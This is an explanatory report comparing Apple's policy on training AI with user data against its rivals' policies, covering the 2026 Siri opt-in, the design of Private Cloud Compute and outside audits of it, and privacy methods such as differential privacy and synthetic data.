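# Apple's policy on training AI with user data, compared with its rivals'

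## What Apple and its rivals say about training on user data

Apple introduced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in June 2024. The features run on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that a company adapts to many tasks. Apple's own are called the Apple Foundation Models (AFM). From June 2024 until September 2026, Apple told the public that it did not train these models on users' private personal data or on their interactions with its products. Its main rivals commonly trained on consumers' conversations, in most cases unless the consumer objected. On 14 September 2026, Apple released iOS 27, a new version of the iPhone's operating system, and began asking users for permission to train on what they say and type to its voice assistant, Siri, and to its Dictation and Translate tools.

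Training uses large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. A company can summarise someone's email at inference and then delete the email, without changing the model. But if the company trains on the email, some trace of it may pass into the parameters and affect answers to other people, and deleting the email does not remove that trace. Apple's promise covered only training. Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* (2024) pointed out that Apple Intelligence makes heavy use of personal information at inference.

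User interactions are what people type or say to a product, its responses, and their feedback on those responses. They are attractive training data because they show what people ask an assistant to do, in their own words and accents, and where the assistant failed them. Published web text shows little of this. A company can try to fill the gap with synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples that usually come from another language model. But Gurman (2025), in *Apple, falling behind in AI, shifts strategy*, reported that Apple's synthetic data did not always resemble what its customers wrote.

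### The pledge and its wording

In June 2024, Apple wrote on its machine-learning research site, "We do not use our users' private personal data or user interactions when training ...". It published a technical paper in July, and the programmer Willison, in *apple foundation language models*, quoted the paper's assurance that "no private Apple user data is included in the data mixture". Thurrott's *Apple Details How It Trains Its AI* contrasted Apple with Microsoft and Google on this point, and 9to5Mac's *Apple doesn't use your data to train Apple Intelligence; other protections* contrasted it with OpenAI, which trained on ChatGPT sessions.

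Apple kept the same wording for two years. DIGITIMES reported the same exclusion in July 2025, when Apple described its second generation of models. Apple (2026) used the sentence again in a summary of its training datasets dated 1 January 2026, the day a California law on training-data disclosure took effect. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced the third generation, AFM 3, and used the sentence twice in one post, under training data and under its principles for responsible AI.

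None of these documents defines "private personal data". A name, photograph or illness that someone has shared on a public blog is personal but hardly private, so on a natural reading the promise never covered it. "User interactions" is broader because it lacks the qualifier "private", and it would include a harmless request for a football score as well as a confession.

The words "our foundation models" also narrow the promise, because Apple trains other models too. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a legal page dated 26 October 2026, says the company may keep data about Siri requests for up to two years and use it to fine-tune Siri, Search, Voice Control, Translate and speech recognition. This needs no opt-in. The data includes the category of a request, whether it succeeded and, if location services are on, roughly where the device was. Apple also stores the full query when Siri carries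 out a search, and uses it to improve Search and Siri, unless the user turns off a setting called Help Apple Improve Search. So Apple too has an opt-out arrangement, for models outside the pledge. The boundary was clearer when Siri was a collection of specialised speech and language systems. The new Siri AI runs on foundation models, and Apple has not explained where fine-tuning "Siri" stops and training a foundation model starts.

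Apple was fairly open about the data it did train on. Its crawler, Applebot, collects public web pages, though not pages behind a login or a paywall, and Apple honours a publisher's instruction to keep a site out of training. The crawl picks up some personal information, which Apple reduces by leaving out sites that aggregate large amounts of personal data and by filtering out items such as national insurance and credit card numbers. A filter for such numbers will not catch personal details in ordinary prose, such as an account of somebody's divorce. In the January 2026 summary, Apple claimed only to remove "certain categories" of identifying information, and offered people a way to object to the crawling of particular web addresses, such as their own blog.

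The other sources in that summary are data that Apple licensed or bought from third parties, open-source datasets, data from study participants, and synthetic data. The summary does not list the sellers. Apple has been collecting text for training since 2018 and images since 2020. It also gathered information about aggregate trends from users who had opted in to Device Analytics, which sends Apple usage statistics from their devices. Apple used techniques meant to hide any individual's contribution to this information.

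Bug reports were a less visible exception. In June 2025 developers noticed that Apple's terms for submitting bug reports allowed the company to train Apple Intelligence models on them, including the diagnostic logs they often contain from the developer's own device. Apple presumably did not consider bug reports to be user interactions covered by its pledge, but a developer could reasonably have read the pledge differently.

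Apple described AFM 3 as custom-built "in collaboration with Google", but its pledge covered only Apple's users and Apple's own training runs. Readers could not infer from it what Google had used to train the models and tools it contributed.

### Siri recordings before iOS 27

Apple had already faced a dispute about consent in 2019, when the press revealed that contractors were listening to Siri recordings to grade the assistant's performance. Apple suspended the work and apologised. In the apology, which iClarified reproduced, the company said it had sampled less than 0.2 percent of requests and admitted that it had not been "fully living up to our high ideals". It then stopped keeping audio by default, made review of recordings opt-in, and allowed only its own employees to listen.

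A class action over Siri and privacy went on for years afterwards. Around New Year 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle it, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple* (2025), but insisted that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles. In a statement that January, Apple (2025) added that it kept recordings only when users had opted in, and used them solely to improve Siri. Apple dropped the word "solely" the following year.

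The older opt-in, Improve Siri and Dictation, still exists. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* says the company asks about it when someone sets up a device or first uses Siri, Dictation or Translate. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, also dated 26 October 2026, users who agree let Apple store data including audio, transcripts, typed requests, Siri's responses, links they open from a search, and requests they send to ChatGPT through Siri. The stated purpose is to improve Siri, Dictation, Search and "limited other language processing functionality", and the terms do not mention foundation models.

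### The opt-in of September 2026

Miller's *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that when users turn on Siri AI, a setup screen titled "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" asks them to "help improve foundation models and Siri". The request covers text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate, and users can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". According to iMagazine's *iOS 27 pyta ponownie o zgodę na udostępnianie danych* (2026), a Polish account of the same report, people who had agreed to the older setting also see the new question. Apple therefore did not simply apply their earlier consent to the new purpose.

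MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, a German report on the version that beta testers saw, criticized the screen for highlighting the consent button in blue and placing a grey refusal button below it. The refusal button's label, "Not Now", also suggests that the question will come back. Under Apple's terms, however, a user who taps it stays out of foundation-model training, whereas some services train on user data until someone objects. Even after a refusal, Apple by default still uses computer-generated transcripts, though not audio recordings, to improve Siri and Dictation.

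Apple reworded the pledge at about the same time. An earlier version of its privacy features page made the promise without exception. In the version of 4 November 2026, Apple promises never to train foundation models on private personal data and interactions "unless you explicitly choose to help improve them". Furno (2026), in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l'entraînement de ses IA*, dated the edit to the week before 14 September and found that the French page still carried the old promise. MacTechNews reported a similar edit to the June 2026 research post, made after the end of August. The sentence it gave as the original does not match the June text, so the exact order of the revisions is uncertain, but they clearly moved from an unconditional promise to one with an exception.

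Apple refers users to the terms of the older setting for details of both, so how long it keeps the new data and who reads it must be inferred from those terms. The limit there is two years, except for the small subset that reviewers have examined, which Apple may keep longer. Only Apple employees may listen to audio. Graders may read a portion of the text, but Apple does not promise in the terms that these graders are employees. A reviewer may also see context that bears on a request, such as the names of the user's contacts or the apps on the device.

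Apple links the data to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, rather than to the user's Apple Account. This makes it harder to piece together one person's history, but it doesn't remove a name or address that the person says aloud. Apple says on the setup screen that it takes steps to remove personal details. Users can turn the setting off at any time and can ask Apple to delete stored requests. According to the privacy features page, Apple may be unable to delete requests that are more than six months old or that reviewers have already examined, because it has cut their link to the identifier.

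It is even less clear how the data reaches Apple. Siri AI sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's server system for AI. Apple says in *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, a legal page dated 14 September 2026, that PCC does not keep the content of requests and that the company cannot see it. Yet Apple does store the interactions of people who opt in. The most likely explanation is that the device sends Apple a separate copy, outside the PCC request, but Apple's legal pages don't describe the mechanism.

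Commentators disagreed about how large a change this was. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) presented it as Apple backing down after finding that it needed customer data. In *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, the developer Tsai (2026) paired a passage from that article, which said Apple had "reversed its stance", with Miller's more relaxed view that Apple would collect the same type of data as before but use it for a new purpose.

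AppleInsider is right about the policy. An unconditional "we do not" became "not unless you agree", and a person who relied on the first version has grounds to call that a reversal. But the article overstates the old position. Apple had promised not to use the data, which is different from saying it didn't need the data. Whether the opt-in is evidence of such a need is a separate question. Miller's reading holds for the prompt itself, where the three products are the same. It holds less well for Apple's later terms, which by 26 October also listed the user's conversation history in the new Siri app. For people who do not opt in, that history syncs between devices under end-to-end encryption, so Apple cannot read it. The content is probably changing too, since people tell a conversational assistant more than they told one they used mostly to set timers.

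### What the rivals do

The table shows five competitors' terms in the second half of 2025, according to their own privacy and help pages. These terms change often, so the current pages are a better guide for anyone deciding what to type into a chatbot.

| Company and product | Consumer default | User's choice | Retention | Human review | Business customers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
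| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains on chats | Opt-out switch; temporary chats stay out of training | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | Staff and contractors may read some chats | No training by default | Late 2025 |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains on chats of adults | Opt-out by turning off activity history | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Yes, including outside contractors | No training on Workspace data without permission | Late 2025 |
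| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains on chats with its AI | No general opt-out in the US; objection form in the EU and UK | No fixed period | Possible, including by outside vendors | No training on prompts to its Llama developer service | Late 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats if a switch, preset to on, stays on | Choice at sign-up or in settings | Five years with training on; otherwise about 30 days after deletion | Staff may read chats that users send as feedback or that safety systems flag | No training by default | October 2025 |
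| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains on chats, except in some countries | Opt-out switch | 18 months by default | Staff may read some chats | No foundation-model training on Microsoft 365 Copilot data | Late 2025 |

All five are more cautious with data from paying organisations than with data from individuals, because companies with legal departments will not hand over their documents for training and the AI developers want them as customers. From 2024 to 2026, Apple gave every iPhone owner protection close to what its rivals were selling to businesses.

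The closest precedent for Apple's change is Anthropic's. Until August 2025, Anthropic also did not ordinarily train on consumer chats. It then asked existing users to decide by 8 October 2025 whether to allow it, using a pop-up window with the switch already on, so users who clicked through without reading agreed to it. Apple's screen has no preset answer, and users must press one of two buttons. Apple's two-year limit is shorter than Anthropic's five years but longer than the 18 months that Google and Microsoft set by default.

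The most systematic comparison of such policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 Stanford University study by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. It examined six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) but not Apple. The researchers coded each company's documents against a list of questions drawn mainly from the categories in California's consumer privacy law. They read supplementary policies and help pages as well as the main privacy policy, because the important statements about chats were often not in the main policy.

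King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. The training material could include uploaded files and health and biometric information disclosed in chats. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats and to draw on customer data from their other products. These findings are tentative because the policies often lacked essential information, so the researchers coded some vague sentences according to their most plausible reading. The study provides strong evidence of what the companies permit themselves to do, but weaker evidence of what they actually do.

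### From policy to practice

The same limit applies to Apple's documents. A privacy policy is some evidence of what a company does, since a company that breaks a published promise risks action by regulators and customers. The Siri settlement shows that this risk is real, although it does not establish whether the allegations were true. But nobody outside Apple has audited its training data against the pledge, for 2024 or any later year. A policy also cannot show how many people have opted in since September 2026, how much of their data Apple has used, or how well Apple removes personal details before using it.

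Outsiders can directly test some of what companies do with user data. In September 2026 researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, published a study of where nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot but not Siri, sent data during use. According to MacTechNews' *Studie*, all nine contacted at least one outside analytics or tracking service, and the researchers counted 124 third-party domains belonging to 44 companies. Such network tests can detect data being sent to third parties, but not training, which takes place inside a company's own systems. Inference on Apple's servers is easier to examine because Apple publishes the software that runs there for outside experts to inspect.

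## How Private Cloud Compute handles requests, and what outside tests found

Companies normally collect and filter large datasets, then train a model on them weeks or months after people typed the text. A server that deletes each request after answering it leaves nothing to add to such a dataset. A company could in principle also adjust a model while it answers a request, but Apple's design prevents this. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 security post in which Apple introduced PCC, the model files on a server have the same protection against tampering as the operating system, so a request cannot alter them.

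This is a stronger assurance than a privacy policy. A company can rewrite a policy, as Apple did in September 2026, and may then try to apply the new terms to data it already holds. If the servers kept nothing, Apple has no old requests to reuse. To start keeping requests, Apple would have to install different server software, and PCC is designed so that iPhones send data only to software Apple has listed in a public log. But the assurance covers only data that passes through PCC, and the iOS 27 opt-in collects some interactions, apparently by another route.

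Apple could not keep requests encrypted while its servers processed them. According to *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, did not scale to large language models. Apple therefore needed a server that could process readable data, such as an email, without storing it.

### The five requirements

Apple's post set five requirements for the system:

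1. Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Apple's staff cannot see the data during processing either.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical restrictions secure the protections, which must not depend on outside components such as the machines that distribute traffic.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even during a serious outage, and cannot load extra software onto it.
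4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen person's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

The statelessness requirement rules out training, and the ban on special access supports it by limiting what can be logged. Ordinary cloud services can record a lot of user data. Apple gives the example of a traffic-distributing machine that logs thousands of user requests while engineers troubleshoot a fault. Such logs could later be used for training. PCC servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of measurements that Apple has reviewed in advance can leave them.

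### One email summary, from request to deletion

Suppose that someone opens a long email in Apple's Mail app and taps Summarize. The device first determines whether one of its own models can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, mapped this division of labour on a Mac running macOS 15.4. The researchers, most of them at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany, found that the Summarize button used PCC, while the short previews that Mail generates automatically came from the device. (A sentence elsewhere in their paper suggests that all emails go to PCC once Apple Intelligence is on, but their own list of features contradicts it.)

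The device makes this choice without telling the user, and the researchers found no setting that restricts it to local models. Users can, however, turn on a report in the privacy settings that lists the requests their device has sent to PCC. Which tasks go to PCC also changes over time. Image generation ran on the device in the researchers' tests, but Apple described it in September 2026 as a task for PCC.

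Our email needs a server, so the device must prove that it may use PCC without revealing whose device it is. It does this with anonymous tokens, which it usually fetches in advance. The device identifies itself to an Apple service and receives a long-lived token as proof of eligibility. It later presents this token to a separate service and receives a batch of tokens, each valid for one request.

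Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, using a technique called a blind signature. In simplified form, the token is a number *m*, and Apple has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a secret exponent *d*. The device picks a random number *r* and sends *m* · *r*^*e*, with all arithmetic modulo *N*. Apple raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*^*d* · *r*, since raising *r* to the power *e* and then *d* gives *r* again. The device divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. Apple can later check the signature with its public key, but it cannot tell which device received the token because it never saw *m* when signing.

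The device's network address could still identify the user, so the device sends its traffic through a relay that another company operates. The relay operator can see the address but cannot decrypt the email, while Apple's servers receive the email without the address. This separation would fail if the two companies pooled their records.

Before sending the email, the device gets a short list of available servers. Each server supplies a cryptographic statement of the software it is running, which the device compares with the public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove one without detection. The device then encrypts the email so that only servers whose software matches the log can read it. The machines that distribute traffic have no information about the user's identity, so they cannot steer a particular person's email to a compromised server.

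A gateway checks the single-use token. The server then decrypts the email, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. In case some data survives this deletion, the server periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, and at every restart it creates new random keys for its storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. According to Apple's September 2026 notice, the company may still record the approximate size of the request and response, the feature involved and the time taken, but not the content.

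### What Dittmar and colleagues found

Dittmar and colleagues were the first to reverse-engineer PCC's software on Apple's devices, working out how it operates from the compiled program. They switched off a Mac's system protections and watched the messages that Apple's background programs exchanged while the Notes app summarised a text. They then confirmed that a research iPhone running iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. Apple offered no general chat window for the PCC model, so they built one that passed their requests directly to the part of the operating system that contacts PCC. According to their June 2026 slides, they sent more than 40,000 requests, mostly to benchmark the model.

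On the main points, the devices behaved as Apple's documents describe. They used the published protocol and contacted a server only for types of request that the local models could not handle.

The researchers also looked for signs that the servers retained earlier requests. A chatbot usually receives the preceding conversation with each new message, but their program sent every question alone, so an answer that drew on an earlier question would have suggested that the server had kept it. They found no such answers. They also repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results, so the model was apparently not learning continuously from use.

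These tests are useful evidence that the server doesn't carry information from one request to the next, but much weaker evidence about training in general, because a company could silently copy requests and use them months later to train its next model. The tests also predate AFM 3 and Apple's use of Google's data centres.

The study found flaws in the handling of tokens. Apple intended that nobody could link one request to another, but the tokens contain information that can reveal that several requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to make this link, so an attacker would have to control such a server, not just intercept the traffic. Even then, the attacker could group the requests but would not learn the person's name unless it appeared in the text. Linking requests would matter more if anyone kept them, because a month of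 requests reveals far more about a person than one does.

Apple's servers also failed to enforce some of the token checks described in its documentation, and sometimes accepted a single-use token more than once. An attacker would need control of a device and valid tokens to exploit this, and would most likely gain extra use of Apple's service rather than access to other people's emails. The researchers reported all the flaws to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

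### What outsiders cannot check

A test run from a phone can't prove that a server deletes an email, because the summary would look the same if the server had kept a copy, so the evidence has to come from the server software. Apple promised to publish every production version of that software within 90 days of its entry in the log, and it provides tools for running the software on a Mac.

But it publishes these versions as compiled programs, with only part of the human-readable source code. Outsiders cannot compile the source and check that the result matches what Apple runs. They have to reconstruct the logic from machine code that lacks the labels programmers normally rely on. A mismatch is a real concern, because one of the token checks that Dittmar and colleagues found missing on the live servers appears in Apple's published source.

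Outside inspection is still useful. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security firm Sentry, describes how one of the firm's researchers used Apple's tools to find a flaw in PCC's server software that undermined its privacy guarantees. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Outsiders would not have had access to a conventional cloud service's software.

Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions PCC servers. The latest report, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), covers the year to 30 April 2026 and names Ernst & Young as the auditor. Such an examination can test Apple's procedures, but it does not let other researchers rebuild the software.

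### The move into Google's data centres

Until 2026, PCC ran entirely on Apple's servers. In June 2026, Apple announced that its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, would run on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, while its other server models stayed on Apple's chips. Apple now has to protect users' requests from Google, which operates the data centers and much of the equipment.

It relies partly on confidential computing, in which hardware isolates and encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that all five requirements still apply and that Apple retains complete control over the PCC software. Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident register of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, it requires security systems from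 at least two independent vendors to verify the software, so that a single compromised supplier cannot vouch for a bad machine.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, said that Apple and Google had built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, made this promise about users' requests: "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Claims Journal, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026).

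Critics questioned how much of this anyone could check. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* argued in June 2026 that the arrangement rested largely on Apple's word until the company opened it to inspection. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that consumers often cannot inspect code, but that openness to researchers and regulators at least helps outsiders validate Apple's claims. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how users could tell where PCC had processed a request and whether the original guarantees held on every vendor's hardware.

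Apple's own announcement partly supported these doubts. It said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so early users could not assume they had full protection. Apple also promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live servers, and to release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

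In July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data* that iOS had begun asking users for permission before some features sent data to Google Cloud. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) added that Google is not allowed to train on this data or retain it "long-term". That is a looser standard than PCC's, under which nothing remains after the response. If the requests run under PCC, Google should have no readable copy to retain. Apple may have added a contractual ban as a second safeguard, or some of these features may use Google's servers outside PCC, but the two reports don't show which.

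### Similar systems at Google and Meta

Google introduced a comparable system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* said that nobody but the user could access personal data in the system, "not even Google". The system erased all context at the end of a task, so, like Apple's, it left no requests for training.

The security consultancy NCC Group examined Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the consultants found a weakness in the relay that could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many simultaneous users would obscure the signal. NCC Group (2025) also noted that its review of several components was limited.

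In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in September that Google plans to have the system store personal context in encrypted form, with the keys only on users' devices. An isolated part of the server would decrypt the context temporarily to handle a request. If the encryption works as described, Google would hold personal data for long periods without being able to read it or train on it, so deletion is not the only technical way to keep requests out of training.

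In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, its own system for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta described the system as stateless, with no access to messages after a session ends, which would also keep those messages out of training. At both companies, though, the protection depends on which service handles a request, and it did not cover the ordinary chats they trained on by default in late 2025.

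## How Apple learns from users without collecting their text

When a server deletes every request, Apple has no record of what people asked for. The opt-in of September 2026 provides such a record from users who agree to it. Apple also has an older source, the statistics that devices send through Device Analytics. It collects some of these using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an observer sees. This should let Apple learn what large groups of people type without learning what any one of them typed.

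Apple has used the local form of differential privacy since 2016. A user's device adds random noise to its report before sending it, so Apple never receives the true data. In the central form, a company collects the true data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, so users have to trust the company with that data.

Hu, Babu and Milani (2026), in *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis*, give the general definition, which compares two databases that differ in one record. The local form compares what two different people might have on their devices. Let x and x′ be any two such sets of data, M the randomised procedure that turns data into a report, and y any report it could produce. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if

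P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y]

No report may be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person's data as from another's. When ε is 0, the report reveals nothing, because everyone is equally likely to have sent it. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2, 55 at ε = 4 and 1.2 million at ε = 14. Reading the report can change the odds of any guess about the sender by at most this factor.

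### A worked example

The oldest way to do this is randomised response, in which people sometimes give a false answer on purpose. In an illustrative example, with numbers that are not Apple's, a company asks 100,000 devices whether their owners have used a certain phrase, and sets ε to 2. Each device sends the true answer with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88, and the opposite answer with probability of about 0.12.

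Suppose that 1,000 owners, or 1 percent, have used the phrase. About 880 of their devices say yes. So do about 11,880 of the other 99,000, because of the noise. The company receives about 12,760 yes answers, and since it knows how often devices answer falsely, it can correct for this:

(0.1276 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.01

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, more than four times the roughly 0.03 points it would have if every device had sent its true answer. In return, the noise lets each owner plausibly deny having used the phrase, because only about 7 percent of the devices that sent a yes belong to someone who used it.

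This method can miss rare phrases. Even if nobody has used a phrase, chance variation in the false answers produces a standard error equivalent to about 135 users, so a phrase needs roughly 400 users to stand out at three standard errors. Adding devices helps only in part. With a million devices, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.13 percent of users, but the number of people needed rises to about 1,300. An unusual medical term or a request in a little-spoken language may never reach the threshold, even if the product works badly for the people who write it.

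### Polling devices about Genmoji

Apple described two uses of differential privacy for Apple Intelligence in April 2025. The simpler one concerns Genmoji, a feature that draws a custom emoji from a typed description. Apple polls randomly chosen devices to learn whether their users have typed a particular fragment of a prompt. A device may answer truthfully or at random, and a random answer can name a different fragment or report no match. Apple sets this noise so that it can discover only terms that hundreds of people have used. The answers carry no network address or identifier that Apple could link to an account.

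The results show Apple which kinds of prompt to test its models on. Apple gives the example "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", which combines several things in one picture. If many people write such prompts, Apple can check whether a new version of the model draws these pictures better.

Polling works only if Apple knows what to ask about, and it can't list every phrase people might type. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, which Apple published in December 2017, explains how the company solved this problem for new keyboard words. There are 52^10 possible ten-letter strings of upper- and lower-case English letters, too many to check one by one. But any part of a popular word must be at least as popular as the word itself. For "Despacito", a device might send a noisy version of the whole word and a noisy version of the fragment "sp" labeled with a small number calculated from the whole word. The server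 finds the most popular fragments, joins those with matching labels into candidate words, and estimates how common each candidate is.

Apple learned slang such as "bruh" and "tryna" this way. It also found truncated words such as "lov" and "kno", which showed that people were accidentally tapping the left-most suggestion above the keyboard. Apple did not say in 2025 whether it polls for Genmoji fragments with the same algorithm.

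### Choosing typical synthetic emails

Counting fragments does not work for whole emails, because hardly any two are alike. For these, Apple uses synthetic data and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The method has six steps:

1. A language model writes a large set of messages on many topics, without access to any user's email. One of Apple's examples is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
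2. Apple computes an embedding of each message, which captures features such as its language, topic and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices that have opted in to Device Analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings of a small sample of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
5. The device reports its choice under differential privacy. Apple learns which messages devices chose most often overall, but not which one any particular device chose.
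6. Apple uses the winning messages to produce training or test data, or writes variations on them for another round. If the tennis message does well, the next set might include one about soccer.

Apple's method trains the model on text that another model wrote, whereas training on the emails themselves could leave traces of their actual words in the model. A real invitation to play tennis can raise the score of the synthetic one, but it can't add the tennis partner's name to it.

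Users' emails still influence the training indirectly. In the same post, Apple repeated its pledge not to use private personal data when training foundation models, and said that this process helps it train its models. The two statements are compatible only if "use" excludes statistics drawn from private emails. That reading is reasonable if the noise is strong enough that no one person's emails noticeably affect the result, which depends on the value of ε.

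In April 2025, Apple was polling devices about Genmoji and planned to extend the method to Image Playground, Image Wand, Memories Creation, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. It was using the email method in beta software and intended to apply it soon to email summaries. Under its privacy notice of September 2026, Apple may collect aggregated trends from opted-in devices about any content that Apple Intelligence processes. The notice does not list the features involved, but it does mention that Apple Intelligence uses common phrases people type to create suggested images and Genmoji. Those phrases probably come from the polling.

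Both methods draw only on users who have opted in to Device Analytics, and these users may not be typical. The setting also covers more than these two methods. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) lists three ways of handling personal data: not logging it, removing it from reports before they leave the device, and protecting it with techniques such as differential privacy. A separate setting, described in Apple's *iCloud Analytics & Privacy*, lets Apple analyze text snippets from email in a user's account after applying techniques such as differential privacy to them.

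### Private Evolution

Apple's email method closely resembles Private Evolution, a family of algorithms that Microsoft researchers designed for images and later adapted to text with others. A general-purpose model generates candidates, and each private record counts as a vote for the nearest one. The algorithm adds noise to the vote totals, selects candidates for the next round, and has the model generate variations on them.

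Apple wrote in April 2025 that it was expanding on "recent research", but named no papers in the text of the post. Two other documents link its method to Private Evolution. The programme of a privacy workshop that Apple (2025) hosted that year lists both founding papers, and one of their authors, Sivakanth Gopi of Microsoft, gave a talk on the method. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) cites Apple's post as an example of industry interest in Private Evolution. McMillan and Talwar work at Apple, so the citation is good evidence that the resemblance is not a coincidence, although it doesn't establish which version Apple runs.

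Their paper also explains why the method works. In the worst case, learning a distribution of embeddings with 128 dimensions would take about 2^128 times as much data to halve the error. But the researchers measured only about 15 dimensions of variation in text produced by language models. If the private data resembles what the model can write, the algorithm has much less to learn. If the model writes nothing like a person's emails, that person's votes are of little use.

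More rounds of voting bring the synthetic messages closer to the real ones, but each round reveals a little more about users' data. To keep the same overall privacy limit (ε), the noise in each round has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds need twice as much noise in each.

McMillan and colleagues found another weakness, which does not come from noise. Suppose 70 percent of the private data falls into one cluster and 30 percent into another, and the algorithm keeps three synthetic examples, two for the larger cluster and one for the smaller. It writes two variations of each. The four variations in the larger cluster get 17.5 percent of the votes each, and the two in the smaller cluster get 15 percent each. If the algorithm keeps the top three, all of them come from the larger cluster, and the smaller cluster is no longer represented. It may never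 return, since later variations start from the examples the algorithm kept.

The researchers propose a selection rule based on both the candidates' locations and their vote counts. They prove that it finds every cluster above a certain size if the clusters are well separated and the starting examples include something near each one. In tests on about 75,000 medical abstracts and 5 million Reddit dialogues, the rule was competitive with earlier versions and covered more of the variety in the real data when ε was large.

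### How much accuracy privacy costs

An alternative to synthetic data is federated learning. Devices train copies of a small model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. Differential privacy, when used, adds noise to those changes. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with Private Evolution and with POPri, the method the paper introduces.

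POPri makes fuller use of the users' feedback than Private Evolution, which discards the unpopular candidates and shows the popular ones to the language model as examples. In POPri, the model writes ten candidates for each of 1,800 prompts, and each device scores every candidate by its average similarity to the device's data. The server combines the noisy scores and, for each prompt, takes the best candidate as a good example and a middle-ranked one as a bad example. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model writes more like the good examples. The lowest-scoring candidate worked poorly as the bad example because it was often so unlike the private data that the model learned little from the comparison.

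The researchers used LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to write the synthetic text. They then used that text to train DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters and is small enough for a phone. One dataset contained 57,000 abstracts from bioRxiv, a site for biology papers, and another contained 134,000 speeches from the US, British and Canadian legislatures. Each abstract or speech stood in for one user. The table shows how often DistilGPT2 correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) at ε = 1.

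| Training of the small model | bioRxiv | Legislative speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Federated learning with differential privacy, better of two methods | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Directly on the private data, without privacy protection | 72.2% | 74.5% |

Hou and colleagues report that on the bioRxiv data, POPri closed 68 percent of the gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52 percent for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10 percent for differentially private federated learning. (The rounded accuracies in the table give 49 percent for Private Evolution.) On the speeches, POPri closed about 48 percent of the gap. In a third test, which used medical abstracts and a different small model, POPri reached 29.4 percent accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 47.6 percent for training directly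 on the data.

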